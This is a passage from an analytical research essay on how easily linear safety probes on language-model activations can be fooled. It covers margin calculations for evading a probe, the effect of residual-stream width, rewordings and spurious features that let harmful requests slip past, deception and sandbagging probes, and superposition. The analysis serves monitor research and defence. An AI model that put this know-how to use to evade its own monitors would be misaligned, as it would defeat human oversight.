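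*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and found much the same pattern. When the limit on reasoning rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%, and resisted about 80% of attempts to extract a secret, up from about 60%. There was no clear gain on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every limit, even though nobody reworded them in response to its refusals.

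They also found a cost. If attackers can read the reasoning as well as the final answer, a longer chain gives the model more chances to write something it shouldn't. If every token carried at least a risk r of this, the chance of it happening somewhere in L tokens would be at least

1 − (1 − r)^L

If the risk is one in ten thousand per token, the overall risk is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the tests, the share of cases in which one 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20%. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A secret is leaked once it appears in the reasoning, but a planted instruction may do no harm if the model mentions it and then ignores it.

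None of this transfers directly to a linear probe, which makes one fixed calculation for each activation and can't use more compute on a difficult case. A developer could have a language model reason about suspicious exchanges instead, but would lose most of the compute savings that make probes attractive.

Longer reasoning helped more against image attacks when the model was already more robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* compares three similar models that process both images and text, with no, a little, and a lot of adversarial training. To make the models spend more computation on a defensive instruction, the team simply repeated it in the prompt up to five times. Under a strong white-box attack, this raised the number of steps the attacker needed from 25 to 63 for the most robust model, but only from 6 to about 7 for the model without adversarial training.

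A second test used 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool different models. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the most robust model's accuracy rose from 62% to 73%, and the accuracy of the model without adversarial training rose from 38% to 44.5%. The team counts only the first gain as statistically significant, but with so few images, the difference between the two gains is weak evidence by itself and less convincing than the white-box result.

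Much larger models did no better without adversarial training. They were tested on the same altered images, but with more answers to choose from. Reasoning raised the accuracy of a 90-billion-parameter Llama model from 27% to 27.5% and that of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 13% to 18%, but neither gain met the team's standard for significance. Reasoning had raised the Qwen model's accuracy by more than ten points on the unaltered images, so the model could use the extra computation on those.

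The team found that longer reasoning did help a 20-billion-parameter model after fairly light adversarial training of its vision encoder, the part that turns an image into vectors for the language model. Before that training, thousands of extra tokens of reasoning had helped little. This fits Xie and Yuille's finding that an image network's robustness depended on its filters.

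## Does a wider residual stream make a probe easier to fool?

A wider residual stream gives someone who can edit activations more coordinates to change. Under some assumptions this makes a linear probe easier to fool, and under others that are about as plausible, it makes no difference. The answer depends on whether the probe's scores move away from the threshold as fast as the norm of the activations grows as width increases, and there is very little direct evidence on that. Width probably matters less for a user who can only type text.

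### The smallest change that flips a linear probe

Suppose a tester can add any vector δ to an activation h. We subtract the threshold from b, so the probe flags h when w·h + b > 0, and w·h + b is the gap between the score and the threshold. Adding δ changes the gap by w·δ, and the flag disappears once the gap falls to zero.

The product w·δ equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. Length here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, written ‖w‖₂. The cosine is lowest, at −1, when δ points in exactly the opposite direction to w. The shortest change that removes the flag therefore has length

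|w·h + b| / ‖w‖₂

This is the margin. Image research usually limits the change to each pixel instead, and a tester can do the same with coordinates. The most damaging change then moves every coordinate by the same amount ε, against the sign of its weight. That lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the smallest ε that works is

|w·h + b| / ‖w‖₁

The toy probe from the introduction had w = (1, −0.5, 0, 2) and scored a harmful activation (0.6, 0.4, 1.5, 0.9) at 1.2, against a threshold of 0.5. The gap is 0.7 and ‖w‖₂ is about 2.29, so the L2 margin is 0.7/2.29, or about 0.31, which is 16% of the activation's length. ‖w‖₁ is 3.5, so changing each coordinate by at most 0.7/3.5 = 0.2 is enough to reach the threshold. The changed activation, (0.4, 0.6, 1.5, 0.7), scores exactly 0.5.

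Multiplying w and b by ten multiplies the gap by ten but changes neither answer, so higher scores on a larger model aren't evidence of a larger margin.

The average margin also has an upper limit, whatever the choice of w. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves that if a linear classifier makes no errors on two equally common classes, its average margin is at most half the distance between the class means. For a probe, these are the means of the harmful and harmless activations.

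The ceiling on a linear classifier's robustness can be very low even when the classifier is perfectly accurate. In Fawzi and Frossard's example, the classifier must distinguish tiny pictures of vertical lines from pictures of horizontal lines, and the vertical ones are very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate them perfectly by brightness, but a change of length 0.1 fools it. A classifier that can multiply pixels together can use the direction of the line, and fooling it takes a change of about 0.71. A nonlinear monitor might also have a larger margin than any linear probe on the same activations.

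### Random changes do much less damage

A random vector is nearly perpendicular to w because some of its coordinates raise the score, others lower it, and their effects largely cancel. A random change of length r typically moves the score by r‖w‖₂/√d, while the worst-case change of the same length moves it by r‖w‖₂. At d = 4,096, the worst-case change moves the score 64 times as far.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that a random change must be longer than the worst-case change to flip a linear classifier's answer more than 1% of the time, by a factor that grows as √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. In their example with 2,500 dimensions, the factor is at least 15. Random noise is also a poor substitute for attacks in training. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained on randomly altered digits still got 86% to 90% of adversarial ones wrong, which was no real improvement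 on ordinary training.

Ordinary computing constantly produces small, unaimed changes of this kind. The same prompt gives slightly different activations depending on how many prompts a server processes together and how it rounds numbers. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using probes for spam and for the sentiment of film reviews. In a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size moved activations by about 1% of their length. Across all the changes of batch size and format, only about one in 1,300 of the probes' verdicts on prompts changed (0.076%).

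A wider residual stream makes a probe more robust to random noise, but this tells us little about attacks. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has a width of 4,096, so a random change 1% as long as the activation should typically move it only about 0.016% of its length towards the probe's boundary. A probe with a margin of 0.1% would almost never flip under such noise, but a worst-case change a tenth as large would be enough to fool it.

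The √d factor is only a rough guide here, because the rounding noise was larger in directions where the activations varied more. Still, another 16-bit format had about an eighth of the noise and flipped about an eighth as many verdicts (0.018%, against 0.14%), as expected if noise flips only the few examples that are almost on the boundary. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than these, since they run at low false-positive rates on harder examples, where margins are smaller.

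### What width does to the margin

Suppose every coordinate of an activation has a typical size of 1, so the activation's length is √d. Let w have length 1, and let a harmful request score 4 above the threshold. The tester then needs a change of length 4. At d = 1,024, the activation has length 32, and the change is 12.5% of it. At d = 4,096, the activation has length 64, and the same change is 6.25% of it. Quadrupling the stream's width therefore halves the relative change that the probe can withstand.

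The result is the same if the tester has to limit the change to each coordinate separately and all the weights in w have the same magnitude. ‖w‖₁ is then √d, so each coordinate has to change by 0.125 at the smaller width and 0.0625 at the larger one.

An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the difference. If the coordinates vary independently, scores within each class have a spread of about 1 at either width. With a gap of 4, both probes would have about the same, very low error rate. Even if a probe were more accurate on a larger model, that would therefore be weak evidence of a larger relative margin.

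The halving depends on the gap staying at 4. If harmful and harmless activations instead differ by the same small amount in every coordinate, each added coordinate helps separate the classes, and quadrupling the width doubles the distance between their means. The gap can then grow from 4 to 8, so the relative change needed stays at 12.5% (8 out of 64). In general, the relative change needed stays constant if the gap grows as √d.

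The first case would apply if a model represented harmful intent with a fixed strength along one direction and used its extra width for other things. The second would apply if the model used a fixed share of its width to represent harmful intent. Real models could fall anywhere between the two, and superposition complicates both cases.

The relative change can also be written as

|w·h + b| / (‖w‖₂ ‖h‖₂)

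When b is zero, this is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the activation and w. Doubling every activation's length doesn't change it. The effect of model size therefore depends on whether harmful activations in larger models point more or less closely in the direction of w.

### How activations grow in real models

Activations get longer as they pass through a model. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that their length grew by a factor of 4.3 across the layers analysed in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B. Growth was greatest in the largest model but nearly as great in the smallest, so there is no clear trend with size.

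The growth is also partly a design choice. The residual stream is a running sum, so it usually gets longer with each addition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that avoids this by dividing the sum by the square root of the number of outputs added so far. If those outputs are independent and equally large, the typical size of a coordinate stays constant.

Developers can choose the residual stream's scale because most current models rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) therefore calls the stream's magnitude "close to free" when the model is processing text, though the magnitude does affect training. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) tracked models with widths from 128 to 4,096 during training and found that their layers' outputs grew by different amounts at different widths, which it attributes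 to the same arbitrariness of scale. Margins of 4 on one model and 8 on another therefore don't show which probe is more robust unless each is divided by a comparable measure of its model's scale.

Dividing by the activation's length can mislead too. Language models often have massive activations, a handful of coordinates that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If one coordinate in the 4,096-wide example had the value 1,000, the activation's length would rise from 64 to about 1,002. The change needed to fool the probe would still have length 4, but it would fall from 6.25% of the activation's length to 0.4%, even though the probe was the same. It would be fairer to compare the change with how much each coordinate normally varies, and Khatri's probes rescaled their inputs in this way.

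Massive activations may make the model itself more robust. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that the two tend to appear together during training. In a small GPT model, 59% of predictions stayed the same under attack. When the team set the four largest activations to zero, only 2% did, compared with 57% when they zeroed four at random. (Zeroing the largest ones also cut ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so it damaged the model in other ways as well.)

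Their explanation uses the margin formula from above, with a neuron's weights in place of w. A very large coordinate can keep an activation far from the boundaries at which neurons switch on and off. I don't expect a probe to benefit much, because massive activations usually depend little on the input. They would add about the same amount to the scores of harmful and harmless requests, and fitting b would cancel that.

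Some evidence suggests that a model's extra width isn't all equally useful. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) increased width sixfold, from 512 to 3,072, and kept depth, training data and training length fixed. Its measure of effective dimension, computed from activation gradients, grew by a factor of less than three, from about 3 or 4 to about 9 or 10. But this measure doesn't involve a probe, and a low effective dimension could occur with either a large or a small gap.

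None of these studies measured the gap. A useful experiment would be to train a family of models that differ only in width, fit the same kind of probe to each, and compare the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activation with the normal variation in activations. Fawzi and colleagues' result implies that this distance also limits how robust any accurate linear probe could be.

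### Are adversarial examples unavoidable in high dimensions?

Several general arguments suggest that high-dimensional inputs make classifiers fragile. The oldest, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is based on linearity. If a linear classifier has n weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can move the score by εmn, which grows in proportion to n. They demonstrated this on a logistic regression classifier, which has the same form as a linear probe. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary handwritten 3s and 7s and 99% of altered ones.

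Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the rate. Networks normally start training with weights that shrink as 1/√n, which keeps their outputs at a steady size. m then shrinks at the same rate, so the shift grows as √n instead of n. This is the fixed-gap case of the width example, where the scores stay on the same scale while the number of inputs grows.

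Their proof covers many kinds of network before training. To test whether the result holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. Vulnerability grew with √n, while ordinary accuracy didn't change. Copied pixels add no information, so the extra vulnerability came from how the networks had learned. Strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on image size, but by then it had begun to reduce accuracy.

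A second group of arguments concerns the geometry of the data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points. But when they searched the inner sphere for errors, they found them at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

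The reason is that in high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. Even if all of its errors are in a cap around one pole, as far from everything else as possible, the cap extends almost to the equator. The average distance to an error is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where p is the classifier's accuracy and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For 99% accuracy this gives 0.10 at n = 500 and 0.05 at n = 2,000. Doubling the distance at n = 500 would mean cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to about two in a million.

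Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to classifiers that make no errors at all, for data inside a cube with sides of length 1. With a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, a random member of a class is either misclassified or within a distance ε of an adversarial example with a probability of at least

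1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

This holds for any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. U is the highest density of the class, and is 1 if its members are spread evenly through the cube. A change of length 1 is then enough at least 99.3% of the time. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 dimensions, a length of 1 is less than 2% of the cube's diagonal.

Real pictures aren't spread evenly through the cube, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how uneven they are. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, they estimated that a class occupies about e^(−0.8n) of the cube. This makes U so large that the formula gives a meaningful probability only for changes averaging about half of the full pixel range, which would ruin the picture. At higher resolutions, the classes took up an even smaller share.

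Attacks still got easier as resolution rose. One of the team's classifiers is a small network trained on the output of a frozen image encoder, much like a probe. When the seed photographs went from 64 to 400 pixels per side, the average squared change per pixel needed for 90% of attacks on it to succeed fell about tenfold. The size of the change therefore fell by a factor of about 3.2, whereas √n scaling would predict 6.25. The team leaves open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

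Shafahi and colleagues had already warned against blaming dimension alone. In their "big MNIST" thought experiment, each pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a square block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling an image's width and height doubles the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation that the best possible classifier can withstand. The image's own norm also doubles, so the relative size of the perturbation stays constant. Networks with ordinary training became more fragile on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained ones behaved as the theorem predicts. CIFAR-10 was much harder to defend than digits enlarged to nearly the same number of dimensions, which they attribute to its more complex images.

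Activations violate the assumptions of these theorems at least as badly as images do. They don't fill a cube or a sphere evenly, and their coordinates can differ greatly in size. The number of texts up to a given length is also finite, so their activations are isolated points, for which U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each point. That makes U finite, but in thousands of dimensions U can still be far too large for the bound to be useful.

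The theorems also require every point to have a label. A monitor could instead flag any activation that looks unlike those ordinary text produces. Shafahi and colleagues discuss a similar "don't know" answer for image classifiers and note that it gives attackers an easy way to degrade the classifier. It might suit a monitor better, because an attacker who triggers it sets off an alarm.

### Fort's count of bits

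*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) reports an early experiment on width and language models. Fort suspected that classifiers are vulnerable because an attacker controls many more input dimensions than there are output dimensions. To test this, he added vectors to the activations of the first few tokens, right after the embedding layer, and counted how many output tokens he could dictate exactly.

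The number of output tokens an attacker could dictate was proportional to the number of activations the attacker controlled. Within the Pythia family, it also rose roughly with width. Controlling the activation of a single token could dictate about 24 output tokens at a width of 512 and 128 at 2,048, but only 105 at 2,560.

Fort converted these results into bits. Each coordinate had 16 bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes nearly 16 bits as well. The number of input bits needed for each output bit is then

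χ = 16d / (κ log₂V)

where κ is the number of output tokens dictated per activation and V is the size of the vocabulary. For the Pythia models, χ stayed between 15 and 25, with no steady trend. Models from other families needed 27 to 49. Width clearly wasn't the only factor, since three of the models had a width of 2,048 and κ ranged from 43 to 128 among them.

A probe's yes-or-no output is a single bit. If Fort's ratio applied to it, an attacker would need to control 15 to 25 bits, or one or two coordinates, to flip it. Even the narrowest model had 512 coordinates for each token, so by this count an attacker could fool a probe at any width, and widening the stream would only add coordinates the attacker doesn't need.

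But Fort set no limit on the size of the change in his attack, and he listed size-limited attacks as future work. Without a limit, an attacker can trivially flip a linear probe by changing any one coordinate with a nonzero weight. In the width example at d = 4,096, with equal weights of 1/64, one coordinate would have to change by 256 to close a gap of 4, although its typical size is 1. Changing every coordinate by 0.0625 would also close the gap. Fort's results measure how much an attacker can control, not how small a change can be.

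### What a user can reach with text

A user who types prompts has far less freedom than Fort's attacker, who edits activations. Each token carries about 16 bits, whatever the model's width. An activation at 16 bits per coordinate has 8,192 bits at d = 512 and 65,536 at d = 4,096. Widening the stream therefore gives more freedom only to an attacker who can edit activations.

Fort compared attacks on tokens and activations in the smallest Pythia model. He had to replace about eight input tokens to control one output token, whereas editing a single activation could control 24. He concluded that turning text into tokens is a powerful defence because it shrinks the space an attacker controls. But tokens gave more control per bit, taking about 8 input bits to control each output bit, compared with 22 for activations. At that rate, controlling a one-bit verdict would take only half a token. The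 bit counts therefore give no reason to think that text can't fool a probe, and the rewritten requests that got past Google's probe show that it can.

Steering a model means adding a vector to its activations to change its behaviour. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that this almost always produces an activation that no prompt could produce exactly.

This gives probes only limited protection. The proof rules out exact matches, but the paper leaves open whether some prompt comes very close. An attacker can also fool a linear probe without a close match, because any activation on the harmless side of the boundary will do. Harmless prompts routinely produce such activations, but the attacker needs a prompt that does so and still gets a useful answer to a harmful request.

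Changing the text can move an activation far. In Khatri's experiments, rounding sometimes led a model to generate different words, and the activation in an early layer then typically moved by about its own length, many times the margins in the width example. But these changes weren't designed to fool the probe, and even by the twentieth generated token, its classification had changed in only 12.9% of the cases where the texts differed.

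A wider stream makes a probe easier to fool with text only to the extent that users can find rewordings that push the activation towards the boundary. In the width example, a random change of the same length as the activation would typically move the score by only 1 at any width, against a gap of 4. But if rewordings pushed the activation even partly towards the boundary, at the same angle in every model, their effect on the score would grow with √d.

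## Do probes rely on features that are easy to change?

Many probes probably rely on features that are easy to change. Tests on examples unlike the training data often show that a probe's scores depend on phrasing, vocabulary or format, all of which a user can change without making a request less harmful. Arguments about how far an activation lies from the boundary take the probe's direction w as given, but it also matters how fitting the probe produced w. Research on image classifiers offers two main explanations for why classifiers learn to rely on easily changed features, one based on patterns in the training data and the other on how networks pack features together.

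### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the first explanation a precise form. For them, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature's usefulness is its correlation with the label:

E[ y·f(x) ]

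Its robust usefulness is the correlation that remains after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every input:

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ]

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary data but not under attack. Ordinary training optimizes only for performance on ordinary data, so it does not favor a robust feature over a non-robust one that predicts the label equally well on that data.

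The team tested this on CIFAR-10 in two experiments. In the first, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training picture, adjusted an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same activations in the network's last hidden layer. They then gave the adjusted picture the original's label. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures classified 85.4% of unaltered test pictures correctly and 21.85% of attacked ones. The corresponding figures were 95.25% and 0% for ordinary training on the original pictures, and 90.83% and 70.90% for adversarial training. Changing only the data therefore made the network somewhat more robust, though much less than adversarial training did.

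The second experiment kept the non-robust features and made the robust ones useless or misleading. The team altered each training picture slightly, so that an ordinary network classified it as another class, and then relabelled it as that class. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures got 63.3% of the unaltered, correctly labelled test pictures right when the team had chosen the wrong classes at random, and 43.7% when every class had a fixed wrong class, compared with 10% for guessing.

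The lower figure is more convincing because it comes from the fixed classes, where the robust features consistently point to the wrong answer. The network must therefore have got its correct answers from something people can't see. With random classes, it could also have used robust features, because the alterations can add a weak trace of one that matches the new label.

### Features or bugs?

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), one of several published replies, showed that some adversarial examples involve no useful feature. Nakkiran altered pictures in ways that exploited quirks of a single network. The altered pictures fooled that network 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary attacks fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new kind of picture, the resulting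 network got only 2.5% of test pictures right, compared with 23.7% with ordinary attacks.

Nakkiran also described a task with no fragile features in the data. A network has to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained on 10,000 pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, gave a different answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

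The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They explained that they had never meant to rule out bugs, and had argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough because useful but fragile features would remain.

How common each kind is seems to depend on the size of the attack. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. They then sorted successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, counting an attack as a bug if it barely affected four copies of the network trained from other random starting points. By their loosest threshold, bugs made up about 40% of successful attacks when each pixel could change by up to 3/255, but 0.2% at the usual limit of 8/255.

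Nakkiran objects to the whole framework on more philosophical grounds, arguing that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous because, for any robust feature, one can invent a function that agrees with it on all real data and behaves wildly everywhere else. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) makes the related point that a feature can count as useful and non-robust merely because it mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Nakkiran's objection has much less force for linear probes, since they can only use directions in activation space. The mixing Goh describes could happen in a probe, because a fitted w can easily be a sensible direction plus some noise.

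### What the definitions mean for a probe

For a linear probe, a feature is the position of an activation along some direction v of length 1. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of σ along v, and a tester can add any change of length up to ε. The worst change shifts the activation by ε along v, or ε/σ after scaling, so

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε/σ

If two directions both have a usefulness of 0.9 and ε is 0.5, the one with σ = 2 has a robust usefulness of 0.65, while the one with σ = 0.5 has a robust usefulness of −0.1. A direction along which activations hardly vary can therefore separate the training labels very well and still be non-robust.

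For a user typing prompts, the allowed changes are instead rewordings that leave the request harmful. A direction is non-robust if such rewordings can reverse it, no matter how large σ is. Directions for topic, style and format are the obvious candidates.

A probe picks up these directions from its training examples, because fitting uses any difference between the harmful and harmless ones. If most of the harmful examples are questions and most of the harmless ones are instructions, a direction that encodes sentence form may separate them just as well as one that encodes harmful intent, and the fitting procedure has no information about which one the developer wanted.

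Take an activation with just two coordinates. The first, h₁, tracks harmful intent. It averages 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The second, h₂, tracks phrasing. It has the same two averages, because the harmful examples happen to come from a source with its own style, but a standard deviation of only 0.5. If the coordinates vary independently and follow normal distributions, the most accurate linear probe weights each one in proportion to its average divided by its variance. That gives 1 for intent and 1/0.25 = 4 for phrasing:

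score = h₁ + 4h₂

With the threshold at 0, this probe is right 98.7% of the time on examples like those it was fitted on, compared with 84.1% for a probe that used only intent. A developer who compared them on more examples from the same sources would choose the first.

Suppose users write their harmful requests in the style of the harmless examples, so that h₂ averages −1. The average score of harmful requests falls from 5 to −3, and the probe catches only 9% of them. The intent-only probe still catches 84.1%. Under the definitions, phrasing is more useful than intent (0.89 against 0.71), but this rewording reduces the robust usefulness of phrasing to zero.

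Editing activations directly wouldn't reveal the weakness. The average harmful activation has a margin of 5/√17, or about 1.21, with the fitted probe and 1 with the intent-only probe. So the fitted probe looks better when a tester adds small vectors to activations, even though it does far worse when a user rewords requests.

The remedy in this example is to include harmful and harmless requests in both styles, equally often, in the training set. Then h₂ would have the same average in both groups, and the fit would give it no weight.

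### What real probes have picked up

Real probes often behave like the one in the example. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted probes for harmful requests on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, training each probe on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sets, but caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful collections.

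This may be because the harmless training set consisted of instructions and one of the two harmful sets consisted of questions, so the probes may have learned largely to tell these apart. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was also usually more than 95% accurate on the original sets. The probes could therefore have done well without representing harm at all, though this doesn't prove that they relied on words.

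In a more direct test, the team had a language model turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When the team rephrased the same harmless content to remove the original sentence pattern, the probes recognised 83% to 100%. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

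Later results are somewhat more favorable to probes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. But on an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Deception probes have similar problems. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) fitted a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on other kinds of deception. Its AUROC was 0.71 on reports about insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). They divided the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations varied most, and searched for the ones that carried over to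 other kinds of deception. Probes that used about 15 of these components, still fitted on the role-playing data, reached 0.93 on insider trading and 0.83 on sandbagging.

The search used labelled examples of the new kinds of deception, so those scores are upper limits that a developer couldn't count on reaching. But they show that the monitored model's activations contained a much better direction than the one the original probe had found. The components that this probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the probe itself. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) gives the same explanation, that a probe can fail on new data because it has learned spurious correlations, even though the model represents the behaviour.

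Cases where the intended property and the suspected shortcut disagree are useful for testing a probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used such cases to test eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The test compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the bracket instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. A probe that tracked obedience would mistake "[11]" for the honest answer. A second test set truth against how likely an answer was, and a third set it against the beliefs of a character the model was playing. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe, whose training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three.

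That last result is encouraging because the new probe was still linear and the main change was to its training data. Many of the patterns that probes pick up stop working when prompts come from a different source, even without an attacker, so more varied training data should remove a good share of them. This differs from the non-robust image features that Ilyas and colleagues studied, which remain predictive on new pictures from the same source. Collecting more such pictures therefore won't make a network stop using those features.

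Trying to remove non-robust features from training data may not remove all of them. When Crawford and colleagues trained a network on pictures from which these features had supposedly been removed, it classified 2.0% correctly under attack at the usual limit, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They traced the gap mostly to new non-robust features that the network had learned. A probe on a frozen model can't create new features, but it can still put weight on any fragile direction that its training examples don't rule out.

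### How overlapping features add up

Superposition could make a probe fragile even if its training data were perfectly balanced. Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1 and each multiplied by the strength a₁, a₂ and so on of that feature in the text. If the probe uses the direction for harmful intent, v₁, as its w, then

score = a₁ + a₂(v₁·v₂) + a₃(v₁·v₃) + …

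Every term after the first is interference from another feature. These terms vanish when all the feature directions are perpendicular, which is possible if the model has at least as many dimensions as features. If it has more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap.

On ordinary text the interference stays small, because few features are active at once and their effects partly cancel. An attacker can make the effects add up instead. Suppose 400 features each have an overlap of either 0.05 or −0.05 with v₁. Changing the strength of one feature by 0.1 moves the score by 0.005. Changing all 400 by 0.1, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 2 without changing the strength of harmful intent. If each change were randomly an increase or a decrease, the score would typically move by about 0.1.

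Choosing a different w can reduce the interference but not eliminate it. A vector with d weights can be perpendicular to at most d − 1 independent directions, and under superposition there are generally more features than that to avoid.

The effect has a simple form when M feature directions are spread evenly through d dimensions. The squares of one direction's overlaps with all M directions, including itself, then add up to M/d. An attacker who can change the feature strengths by a total length of r can therefore move the score by up to

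r × √(M/d)

At one feature per dimension this is r, and at nine features per dimension it is 3r.

The formula √(M/d) doesn't apply to a tester who edits the activation directly, because how much that tester can change doesn't depend on how many features the model stores. Superposition matters for attackers who work through the input, because a change in wording can slightly alter many features at once. Real users can't set each feature's strength independently, so the formula describes an attacker with more control than they have.

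Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first measured this effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them per dimension. They then attacked the networks by changing each input by up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how much of this applied to real networks, since other convincing explanations of adversarial examples don't involve superposition.

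Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the relationship between superposition and vulnerability in both directions. In toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition again meant more vulnerability, apart from a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. Some of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

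Their evidence from a real network is weaker. They couldn't directly measure superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy. The error was lower for more robust versions of the network. They could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but adversarial training may make a network discard detail. That would leave simpler activations, which are easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlap as much as before. They also found that attacked pictures activated up to 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as ordinary ones, as one would expect if attacks work by combining many small overlaps.

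The clearest causal result comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They used a toy classifier whose task has an exact rule, so they could check whether an attack had changed the right answer. When the classifier had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When they added classes without adding dimensions, robust accuracy fell steadily. The attacks that a standard search found were also close in direction to those they had calculated from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

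This shows that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not, as the team points out, that it's necessary. Their image classifiers suggest it isn't. When they forced the ten classes of CIFAR-10 through two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes very well (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded.

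These experiments also differ from probing in the kind of overlap involved. Stevinson and colleagues mostly studied overlap between the classes a network has to choose from, but a probe for harmful requests has only two classes. For a probe, the relevant overlap is between harmful intent and the thousands of other features in the residual stream, which are much harder to identify than classes.

### What should happen as models grow?

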